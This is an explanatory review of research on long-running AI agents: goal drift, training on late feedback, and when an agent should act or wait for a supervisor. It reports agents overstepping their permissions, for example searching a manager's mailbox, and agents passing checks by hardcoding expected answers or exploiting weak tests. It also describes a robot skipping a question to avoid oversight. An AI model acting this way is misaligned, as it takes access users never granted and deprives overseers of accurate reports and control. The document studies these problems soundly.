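The new agent also needs instructions on whether to undo its predecessor's work. In one run, Qwen identified profit as its new goal and called two low-growth stocks "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". Menon and colleagues tested a clearer instruction stating that the budget included money already invested. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently after a handover, which it had not done reliably without it. Most other models improved only slightly or not at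 all.

Another option is to tell the new agent the goal and the current state of the work, but not the previous agent's reasoning. Menon and colleagues didn't test this, and the new agent would also miss any good reasons for earlier decisions.

### Why agents drift

Imitation is the explanation for drift with the most evidence. A language model tends to continue the patterns in the text it has read, including its own earlier actions. Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agent had said and done in the first phase with random text. The more of this text there was, the higher the agents scored for drift afterwards. Models that had drifted more in the original task also tended to do worse in this test, although most of these correlations weren't statistically significant. The handover experiments are stronger evidence, because Qwen and Gemini kept to their goals through 30 quarters of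 pressure when the record contained their own good decisions, but drifted when it contained GPT-4o mini's bad ones.

Agents may also drift because instructions lose influence as more text separates them from the agent's next action. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than after a real first phase and grew only a little with length. Distance alone therefore explains little of the drift, at least up to the roughly 39,000 tokens they tested. But a model can easily ignore a repeated token, so the test doesn't rule out that instructions lose influence among thousands of relevant messages.

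An agent might also mistake a means for the goal. When Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal after a first phase followed by pressure, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong goal, or a mixture of the right and wrong goals, in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Without the pressure, wrong answers were almost always mixtures, so the means had rarely replaced the goal completely. The newer models mostly stated the right goal but failed to act on all of it, which suggests that this confusion is no longer the main problem.

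A model's values may also cause it to drift from its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in random order and one rule to follow throughout. Comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. When the rule favored speed over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth request, but it drifted far less from a rule that favored security. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave up some rules more readily when the arguments were based on security or privacy. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 abandoned a privacy rule in one test.

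The requests came in random order, so the later ones weren't harder. But the agent had read more comments by the time it reached them, so the repeated arguments may matter more than the length of the run. Some of this behavior may also not count as drift. One rule told agents to write passwords directly into the code, and some comments looked like urgent notices from a security or legal team, so a careful programmer might have stopped to ask, too.

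### Long runs without pressure

Agents seem to drift much less when nothing pushes them toward another goal. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build 108 video games from written descriptions. A run typically took several hours and around a thousand calls to the model. An AI reviewer then examined samples of the agents' work from each quarter of the run and judged whether each action still served the task.

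Between 96 and 100% of actions complied. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in every quarter. Kimi K3 rose from a low of 84.5% in the first quarter to 96.2% in the last, whereas drift would be expected to lower its score over time. Most of its violations concerned how it was supposed to work, such as starting to write code when it should only have been planning.

Bai and colleagues separately measured whether agents kept to their own plans. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its plan in 100% of actions at the start and 91.4% in the last quarter. Almost all the departures still served the goal, so a supervisor who compared the work only with the original plan would have mistaken useful changes for drift.

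This is good evidence that current agents don't forget a clear task after a few hours. But an agent can work on the right game all day and still build it badly. The best configuration scored only 64.7 out of 100 on whether its games worked as specified.

Jobs that last for weeks may be harder. In *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents monitored replayed news, markets and social media over several simulated weeks. One agent running on Claude Haiku delivered its daily digest for a week, slept for three, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. More often, an agent chose a poor routine at the start and kept it. A supervisor's first check is therefore especially valuable, because a bad routine is visible within a few days.

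Some agents also exceed their authority early on, which a test for gradual drift could miss. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks with a tempting shortcut they had no permission to use. An agent asked to draft an email, for example, might search a manager's mailbox for extra details. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43 to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data early on. The researchers kept only tasks on which trial agents had overstepped at least twice in eight attempts, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. The shortcuts were usually unnecessary, since on 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping.

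### Reminders and AI supervisors

Firm instructions at the start are the simplest remedy for drift, but they didn't prevent it after a long first phase. Restating the goal during the run might help more. The closest test is in *Remember When It Matters* (2026), where a separate memory agent decides when to remind the working agent of something from earlier in the run. These reminders improved performance more than just making the memory available. They covered any information relevant to the next decision, so the result doesn't show the effect of repeating the goal alone.

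In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) had one AI model supervise another as it searched for answers to questions. The supervisor could either step in with guidance or let the agent continue. Without help, the agent averaged 42.7 out of 100. With about one intervention per question, an untrained supervisor raised this by 1.84 points and a trained one by 6.66. The same training produced gains of only about three points for a model that planned the work beforehand and two for one that checked it afterwards.

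More frequent intervention by the trained supervisor raised the gain to as much as 17.11 points, although each intervention helped most when there were few. Frequent intervention by a poor supervisor did harm. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.14 points and more than doubled the number of turns the agents took, while a trained one raised the score by 5.34 points.

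These results support stepping in during a run, but they are weaker evidence about goal drift in the narrower sense. Shen and colleagues also count it as drift when an agent keeps searching for something it has already found. The supervisor was also a newer and stronger model than the agent, so some of the improvement may come from better ideas about how to answer the question.

Jin and colleagues tried a remedy that requires no intervention. They started three agents on the same job and each day accepted only the work of the one with the best results so far. When the job was to predict which Reddit posts would become popular, this improved scores in every setup, at about 1.6 times the cost on average. It didn't consistently help agents detect important news, where a bad early routine wasn't the main problem.

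### No test of late human feedback

No published experiment on goal drift appears to have varied how often or how late a person gave an agent feedback. Shen and colleagues varied the frequency of intervention, but their supervisor was an AI model and the agent waited for its guidance. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the feedback came automatically from later outcomes, such as how popular a post became.

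In Arike and colleagues' experiments, a simulated management told the agent about once every five quarters that no investments were available. The researchers included these messages partly to signal that management was present and would speak up if it wanted a change of strategy. They didn't compare agents that heard from management often with agents that rarely did, so we don't know whether the frequency of messages affected drift. A direct test could use the same task, have a person correct the agent after 1, 10 or 30 quarters of drift, and measure how much of the portfolio the agent then fixed.

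## Training AI agents on feedback that comes late

Developers can still train a model on a judgment that arrives after the run has ended. But that judgment is often a single pass or fail for hundreds of steps, and developers need a way to determine which steps to encourage. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, whether the run had five steps or 500. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that a single reward at the end gives less information about each step as runs get longer. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), calls credit assignment (working out how much each step contributed to the result) the core bottleneck in training language models by trial and error.

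### Eight runs, two successes

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train a model on results alone. The model attempts the same task several times, and each run gets a score, called its advantage, that compares it with the others:

advantage = (reward of the run − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and two of eight runs pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, which gives:

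- each successful run: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each failed run: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

When feedback comes only at the end of a run, training makes every action in a successful run more likely and every action in a failed run less likely. *SHARPO* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds a suitable product but selects the wrong option before buying it. The good search gets the same score as the mistake, −0.58.

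This partly corrects itself over many runs. If a useful search appears in both successful runs and three failed ones, its scores add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73, assuming runs of equal length. But if all eight runs include the search, the total is zero. A useless step that happens to appear only in the two successful runs totals +3.46. Such coincidences average out only with a lot of data, and long runs are expensive to collect.

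If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸) when the agent succeeds 5% of the time, and in 92% when it succeeds 1% of the time. The whole group must also wait for its slowest run. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes newer systems that avoid this by updating the model as each run arrives.

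Giving agents partial credit for meeting some of a task's requirements may not improve training much. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan trips within a budget and other constraints. Their largest model succeeded on 60.9% of 1,000 test tasks when trained with a pass-or-fail reward, and on 62.8% when the reward also counted each requirement the plan met. Chance could easily produce that difference. Partial credit shows which requirements a plan missed, but not which step caused the problem.

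### People labeling every step

People can also judge each step themselves. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 math problems. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, a second model that scores steps nobody has labeled.

The researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highly, so that people wouldn't spend time on obvious errors. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) reports that about 95% of the data was collected this way.

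Chen and colleagues report that labeling each step produced a significantly better reward model than labeling only final answers, but they consider it too expensive for training agents. At 30 seconds per label, 800,000 labels would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Labeling 75,000 agent runs of 300 steps each would require 22.5 million labels.

An agent's steps are also harder to judge. A line of algebra is right or wrong as soon as it is written, but whether an agent was right to install a program may depend on what happens hours later. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers therefore have to estimate the value of an agent's action from the eventual outcome.

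*MM-PRM* (2025) describes one automatic method, which restarts from a step several times and counts how often the continuation succeeds. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 10 but only one of eight after step 11, step 11 was probably a mistake. This works well for short math problems, but for an agent, each continuation could take hours, and nobody can restart from the moment before it sent an email.

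Another option is to have a model write the labels. In *PRO-Step* (2026), such labels matched people's in 84% of cases across 50 runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with auditors was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people corrected 46 of 450 automatic labels, or about 10%. At that rate, a run of 300 steps would have about 30 wrong labels. Random errors would partly cancel out over many runs, but errors the labeling method makes consistently would not.

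### Finding the mistake after the run

Labeling every step may be unnecessary if only a few of them caused the failure. Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, train an agent on those few steps:

1. After a failed run, the model reads the whole record, picks up to three steps that contributed to the failure, and writes a correction for each.
2. The model returns to each of these steps and reads the correction along with the history up to that point. This changes how likely it is to choose each possible action.
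3. Training teaches the model to make the same choices without seeing the correction. The other steps are left alone.

Reading the whole record matters because mistakes often become visible only later. If an agent's wrong assumption in step 2 causes an error message in step 9, the correction belongs at step 2.

The researchers tested a small model with four billion parameters on BFCL v3, which requires a series of calls to software functions, and AppWorld, which consists of tasks in simulated apps. The table shows average success rates over four attempts per task.

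| Training method | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Feedback on every step | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Corrections applied to the whole run | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| HINT-SD | 41.9% | 18.5% |

HINT-SD was also faster than giving feedback on every step, taking 37 seconds per training update instead of 85.

A separate test varied when the agent received a correction. Giving it at the start of a new attempt raised the agent's success rate on BFCL v3 by 2.7 percentage points. Replaying the failed run and giving the same correction just before the mistake raised it by 8.7 points. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points, respectively.

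Yeo and colleagues had a stronger model check the diagnoses, and it judged that 91% of the chosen steps had contributed to the failure. When it looked for the mistakes independently, it chose the same step for 85% of the errors that had produced an error message, but for only 57% of errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation. Most of the remaining choices were off by one step. No person checked either model, so both could miss the same mistakes. Accuracy seems to matter, since training on the stronger model's corrections raised the success rate on BFCL v3 to 48.6%.

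The runs were also short. More than 80% of the chosen steps were among the first eight, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could find the cause of a failure in a run of several hundred steps.

### Scoring whole segments of a run

Du and colleagues keep GRPO but adjust the score for each segment of a run, such as a passage of reasoning or a single action. They give a copy of the model a successful run from the same group. If the copy assigns a higher probability to a segment of a failed run with that run as context, the segment was probably useful, and they reduce its penalty. They increase the penalty if the probability falls.

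In the example above, the shopping agent's failed run scored −0.58. If its good search got a weight of 0.85 and its wrong selection a weight of 1.15, their scores would be −0.49 and −0.66. The weights range from 0.8 to 1.2, so a good step in a failed run gets a smaller penalty but never a reward.

In theory, this comparison can identify useful steps exactly. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 25% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, the step is then twice as common at that point in successful runs as in all runs. A model that accurately predicted successful runs in general would therefore assign the step twice its usual probability. But the copy is given only one successful run, so the comparison may mark a good step on a different route to the goal as a mistake.

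With a seven-billion-parameter model, SHARPO raised the average success rate over three training runs from 70.6% to 84.9% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and from 66.2% to 75.3% on WebShop, an online shopping task. The smaller gain on WebShop is more convincing because GRPO's results varied much more between training runs on ALFWorld than on WebShop.

It is less clear that the comparison with a successful run caused these gains. Du and colleagues mixed only 20% or 5% of the adjustment into the ordinary score. At 5%, the comparison changes the score of a segment of average length by at most 1%, yet this setting gave the best result on ALFWorld. SHARPO also gives short segments more weight, which can change their scores much more. The main experiments don't test this weighting separately, so it may explain part of the improvement.

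### APOLLO: people who look in on a long run

HINT-SD and SHARPO can't help much if an agent almost never succeeds at a task and doesn't know what it did wrong. *Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents APOLLO, in which people guide an agent through such tasks and developers then train a model on the record of those runs. A run can last more than 30 hours, but nobody has to watch it continuously.

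The tasks were pieces of AI research, such as cleaning a dataset or designing a reward for training another model. Claude Sonnet 4 worked on 18 of them, with time limits of 5 to 48 hours, while two people looked in. Their screen showed:

- a menu for switching between tasks
- the agent's full history, with a keyword search and a view of exactly what the agent had in its context at each step
- the latest output from every machine the agent was using
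- recent changes to files and recent web searches
- a box for sending the agent a message at any time

The system held each message until the agent finished its current step. It then delivered the message, marked as coming from a real user, along with the result of that step. The agent never had to wait for a person.

The two people decided when to check on the agent. For example, they could check every ten minutes while it wrote a training script and every six hours while the script ran, and they didn't have to check at night. Fu and colleagues asked them to give the agent general advice where possible, such as telling it to read a tool's documentation instead of writing out the settings for it.

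### Which steps APOLLO keeps

Even a guided run contains many bad steps. Simple rules excluded actions that had produced an error message, and an AI model looked for other bad actions. Its instructions were to exclude actions that:

- went against a person's advice, including actions taken before the advice arrived
- changed a file without first checking what was in it
- ignored a script that the task provided
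- used a slow software library or left most of the available processors idle
- requested another evaluation when nothing had changed

The AI model was supposed to keep steps that involved systematic debugging, exploration, backups or waiting for a long job to finish. The excluded steps stayed in the record as context for the new model, but it wasn't trained to imitate them. A message that arrived hours late could therefore still improve the training data by marking earlier steps as mistakes.

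Other research suggests that training on less of a long run can work better. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained agents to imitate a stronger model's runs. Agents trained on the first 12,000 tokens of each run solved 29 test tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 26 for agents trained on the first 16,000. In another test, training on a selected half of the later material produced 122 successful attempts, compared with 110 for training on all of it. The selection favored continuations that were already likely under the partly trained model, so nobody had to judge whether the steps were good.

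### What the guidance achieved, and what it cost

Fu and colleagues trained another model, GLM-4.5, on the APOLLO records and tested it without human help on the 20 research tasks in *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). A score of 0 means no improvement on a simple baseline, and a score of about 80 matches the researchers' reference solution.

| Model | Average final score |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 without further training | 11.85 |
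| Trained on runs without human guidance | 12.66 |
| Trained on guided runs, including the bad steps | 18.46 |
| Trained on guided runs, without the bad steps | 21.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, working without guidance | 24.01 |

Training the model to imitate Claude's unguided runs hardly helped, whereas adding human guidance raised the score by 73%. (The abstract gives this gain as 28%, which doesn't match the paper's results.) The trained model also became more patient and kept improving its results for up to 16 hours, while the untrained one stopped improving after about four. In one case, the untrained model checked a job every 30 or 60 seconds and stopped it while it was still loading.

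These results are promising but uncertain. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and one task accounts for about two of the ten points gained over the untrained model. Ten of the 18 training tasks came from the same research papers as test tasks, although the tasks themselves differed, so some of the gain may come from learning to use particular tools rather than from better judgment on long tasks in general.

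Fu and colleagues say their method costs less than having people follow every step, but they don't report how many hours the two people spent. The time limits of the 18 tasks add up to 577 hours. If each check took five minutes, checking every six hours would take roughly eight hours in total, and checking every ten minutes would take roughly 290 hours.

Preparing the tasks probably took longer. Each InnovatorBench task required between three days and two weeks of work, and Fu and colleagues describe the workload for their own tasks as similar. For 18 tasks, that comes to between 54 days and 36 weeks. Fu and colleagues didn't compare different intervals between checks, so the experiment doesn't show how late advice can be before it stops helping.

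### Passing the check without doing the task

Every method so far relies on somebody or something judging the work correctly. The most dangerous error is a false pass, where an agent passes the final check without doing the task.

| Method | What has to be right | Effect of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The final result | Training encourages every step of the run |
| Step labels | The label on each step | Little, if the labeler recognizes the bad steps |
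| HINT-SD | The final result and the model's diagnosis | Nobody looks for the mistake, because the run didn't fail |
| SHARPO | The final result, and the successful run as a guide | The run may become the example for judging failed runs |
| APOLLO | People's advice and the choice of steps to exclude | A person may notice, but otherwise the bad steps may stay in the training data |

False passes can be common. Chen and colleagues discuss SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real software bugs. An inspection of passing fixes found that for 33%, the solution was already in the bug report or its comments, and another 31% passed only because the tests were too weak. Excluding these cases lowered one leading system's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%. Another benchmark counted empty responses as successes. These flaws distorted measurements of agents, and the same flaws in training would teach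 an agent to exploit them.

GRPO makes this worse on hard tasks. Suppose an agent attempts a task honestly in seven runs and fails, but passes in an eighth by writing the expected answer directly into its code. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so every step of the dishonest run gets an advantage of +2.65 and every step of the honest runs gets −0.38. If the trick spreads to all eight runs, every advantage is zero, and nothing in the scores favors an honest solution. A person who discovers the trick a week later will have to fix a model that has already learned it.

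Developers can make cheating harder by running the grading program outside the agent's workspace, as InnovatorBench does. The agent then can't change the program, but it can still exploit a weak test. A proof checker is much harder to exploit, but most tasks don't have one.

An agent judged on each step can still learn to produce steps that only look good to a reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* therefore proposes checking each step with ordinary programs, for example to confirm that a result has the required form. Such checks are harder to fool, but a result can have the right form and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues add that developers may use similar step scores to train an agent and to test it. If both sets of scores measure progress wrongly in the same way, the agent will seem to improve even when its work does not.

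## When an agent should wait for an answer

Late feedback can improve an agent's next run, but it can't settle a question that comes up during the current one. If an agent is unsure about its next step and its supervisor won't answer for hours, the agent can go ahead, stop and wait, or send the question and do other work in the meantime.

### Weighing the wait against the risk

As an illustration, a simple calculation can compare acting now with waiting for an answer. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and q the chance that the supervisor would catch the error. The answer takes D hours to arrive, and each hour of delay adds a loss of c.

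- expected cost of acting now: p × L
- expected cost of waiting: p × (1 − q) × L + c × D

Waiting is therefore cheaper when:

q × p × L > c × D

Suppose a user leaves a coding agent alone for 12 hours overnight, and each hour of delay costs $20. The agent's next action has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the user would catch 80% of such mistakes.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
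|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only copy of an archive | $10,000 | $400 | $240 | Wait |
| Making a change that someone can repair | $500 | $20 | $240 | Act and report |

The agent should wait when the potential loss exceeds $6,000. If it were at Mars with an attentive supervisor, a 40-minute wait would cost about $13 and the threshold would fall to about $333, so the agent would also ask about the repairable change.

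Waiting costs less when the agent has other work to do. If it has nine hours of useful work that doesn't depend on the answer, it loses only three hours, or $60, and the threshold falls from $6,000 to $1,500. Switching tasks sets people back somewhat, though, as when the Deep Space Habitat crews lost their place in a procedure.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The agent has to estimate these numbers, and small errors can reverse the decision. With $10,000 at stake, it should wait if the chance of a mistake is above 3%. If the chance is 5% but the agent estimates 2%, it will act, accepting an avoidable expected loss of $400 to save $240. Claude Code seems to have some sense of when it is unsure, but this decision would require a risk estimate accurate to within a few percentage points. Agents can also be overconfident, like the models that overrated their own work in Epoch AI's tests.

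Errors about the size of a loss can be worse than errors about its probability, because a loss has no upper limit like the 100% limit on probability. An agent might estimate the loss from a deletion at $500 because it believes there is a backup. If the backup is empty, the loss is $10,000 and the agent should have waited.

The answer may also be out of date by the time it arrives. If there is a 50% chance that events will make the answer useless before it arrives, the benefit of waiting for the $10,000 decision falls from $400 to $200, and the agent should act. An outdated approval can do harm if the agent treats it as permission for something that has since become dangerous. One remedy is to ask for a conditional answer, such as approval to go ahead only if the pressure is still above a certain level.

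The rule also assumes that each hour of waiting does the same amount of harm. That is roughly true for a spacecraft in safe mode, but not for a crew with a worsening leak. And it treats a 5% chance of losing $10,000 like a certain loss of $500, which makes sense for a company that makes thousands of such decisions but not for a crew that could not recover from losing its ship.

### Asking a mentor to avoid a catastrophe

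*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can't learn by trial and error because some errors are irreparable. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances over the whole run. Even an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

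The agent never learns how risky an action was. It can only assume that advice for one situation works nearly as well in a similar one, and that the possible loss from reusing it grows in proportion to the difference between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's performance against the mentor's, so their guarantee is only as good as the mentor's judgment.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. Advice about one region reveals nothing about the next, so an agent that rarely asks must guess in most of them.

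The second result is positive, but it requires the mentor's behavior to follow a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for a past case in which the mentor chose that action. If the nearest such case is too different from the present one, the agent asks. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Over a long run, its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps in which it asks approaches zero.

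That share may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation and the run has T steps, the upper limit on the share shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, this limit falls by 90% when n is 1 but by only 28% when n is 10. Describing a real situation usually takes far more than ten numbers.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), extends the guarantee to agents that must also do useful work when their actions have lasting effects. The guarantee still requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and the researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

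In both papers, the mentor answers without delay, within the same step and before the agent acts. The guarantees would still hold with a slow mentor if the environment didn't change until the answer arrived. Otherwise, the agent would also need a safe way to wait, which the theory doesn't provide.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, examines whether an agent has any reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

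Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Switching itself off is worth 0.

- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4
- waiting for a human who always decides correctly: 0.9 × 10 = 9

The difference of 5 is the expected loss that the human prevents, or q × p × L with q = 1, p = 0.1 and L = 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human, and does strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. But in their game, waiting takes no time and causes no loss. In this example, acting would be better if the delay caused a loss of more than 5.

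The result also weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human gave the wrong answer 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 3.4, and the robot should act without waiting. Much of the loss comes from the human blocking good actions, which the simple waiting rule ignores. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Their model is more forgiving than this calculation because it assumes people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

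In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider what happens when the human and the AI know different things. In their example, an AI agent has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

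| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human has to answer without knowing which code the agent has. The human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The agent does better if it runs the older code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asks only about the newer code, which might crash the computer. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 on average.

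Although the human is perfectly rational here, the agent should sometimes act alone because its question leaves out what the human needs to know. If the agent could say which code it had, the human could approve exactly the right combinations, and the average payoff would be 2. Asking about the older code would then prevent a loss of 1 in half of cases, so asking would be worthwhile if the wait reduced the payoff by less than 0.5.

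Reducing the gap in knowledge between the human and the agent can backfire. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the agent less, can make it best for the agent to ask less often. They too assume a single decision and no penalty for asking, so their game has no delay either.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, drop the assumption that asking a question takes no effort from a person and no time from the agent. The best agent then sometimes acts on an uncertain plan without asking. They consider such an agent more useful than a household robot that asks before it rinses each plate, as long as the agent still stops when told to.

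### Models in which the answer takes time

Some models do include slow answers, and the one closest to the waiting rule came out of failures in a real system. Electric Elves, at the University of Southern California, gave members of a research group software assistants that could reschedule meetings for them. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) reports that an assistant would at first wait indefinitely for its user's decision while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then had it act alone after five minutes without a reply. One assistant wrongly canceled the group's weekly meeting when the time limit passed. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

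Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with a calculation based on how likely the user was to answer by a given time, how much better the user's decision would be than the agent's, and how quickly the losses from waiting grew. The agent should take the decision back once it expects to lose more by waiting than it would gain from the user's better judgment. In the overnight example, where a reply is worth $400 and each hour of waiting costs $20, the agent should keep waiting as long as the chance of a reply in the next hour is above 5%.

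If the chance of a reply and the hourly cost of waiting never change, an agent that was right to start waiting should never give up. If the hourly cost rises, as it does when more people are sitting in a meeting room, the agent should eventually decide for itself. It can also help to make more time for a reply, for example by postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. This helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, since a user who is very unlikely to answer won't use the extra time and one who is about to answer doesn't need it.

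The system used this method for several months and made thousands of decisions, which its developers describe as consistently sensible. Users could also forbid particular actions, which was useful protection against bad estimates.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that send their questions to the same person, who is available only some of the time. An agent that lacks information can ask for it, search old records or do other work. It can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

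Other work can make it better to ask sooner. In one of their examples, the person is available half the time and a search has a 50% chance of success. A search costs 0.1, while sending a question, answering it and each period of delay cost 1 each. The expected total costs are:

| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

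An agent with nothing else to do should search before asking, because it might avoid bothering the person. An agent with other work should ask at once, because it can do that work while the person answers, but a search would postpone it. The difference in time and effort is small, but asking at once raises the chance that the person will have to answer, from 50% to 75%. A supervisor who judges agents by how rarely they ask would therefore penalize some good decisions.

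When several agents need answers from one supervisor, the best order depends on all of their tasks. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B's probably isn't. If those are the only two tasks, the supervisor should answer A first. If a third task needs an answer that only the supervisor can give, it is better to answer B first and let A's agent search the records, since the search will probably succeed and leave the supervisor free for the third task. In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for these competing demands on the supervisor's time cost 18 to 31% less on average than three common rules for deciding when to ask.

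Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always correct and that an agent can't finish its task by guessing. Their model can therefore help an agent decide what to do while it waits, but not whether to risk acting without an answer. The model also fits a busy supervisor better than a distant one, because the answer arrives as soon as the person turns to the question.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with a system that has to learn when to consult busy experts, whose feedback arrives late and only for the cases it passes to them.

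A question is also useless if the supervisor doesn't take it as a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has detected a broken shelf. The operator can't see the damage and thinks the robot's next move has a 70% chance of gaining 430 and a 30% chance of losing 840. That is an average gain of 49, so the operator would approve the move. The robot has detected the danger but expects approval, so it goes ahead without asking to avoid the penalty for asking. If both understood a question to mean danger, the operator would stop the robot. Tong shows that people can learn this meaning over repeated rounds, though it takes one round for a question to change how they respond.

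### Flight rules

A supervisor can avoid some of these waits by answering questions before they come up. For example, NASA teams write flight rules before a flight to decide what to do if particular things go wrong, including when to abandon a landing. A team can debate these rules for weeks, with all its experts present, instead of deciding in seconds during the flight.

The Apollo 11 landing is an example of this kind of preparation. The lunar module's computer displayed a 1202 alarm, which the crew didn't recognize, and mission control told them within about half a minute to continue. The team had listed which alarms required an abort after a controller unnecessarily called off a simulated landing earlier that month because of a similar alarm.

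Preparation saved time for the controllers, but the crew still had to ask. At Mars, the crew would have needed the list on board. Advance decisions also help only if somebody foresaw the problem and people recognize it when it occurs. Apollo 13's lifeboat plans covered other emergencies, and during the space station's cooling failure, nobody noticed a dangerous temperature for days. These cases don't show how often flight rules work.

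### Commander's intent

Armies and navies have long had the same problem with orders. A commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation should achieve, so that subordinates can change the plan when circumstances change and they can't reach the commander. Before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Nelson told his captains that if they couldn't see or understand his signals, "no captain can do very wrong" by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. IDA, an American defense research institute, credits the victory partly to the authority Nelson gave his captains. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that clear statements of intent matter more as communications become less reliable.

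Subordinates often misjudge what their commander wants. In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods describe a simulation in which company commanders matched their senior commander's intent in only 34% of situations, even though the military has set methods for communicating it. The successful company commanders first found out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred back to the written intent, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units before acting.

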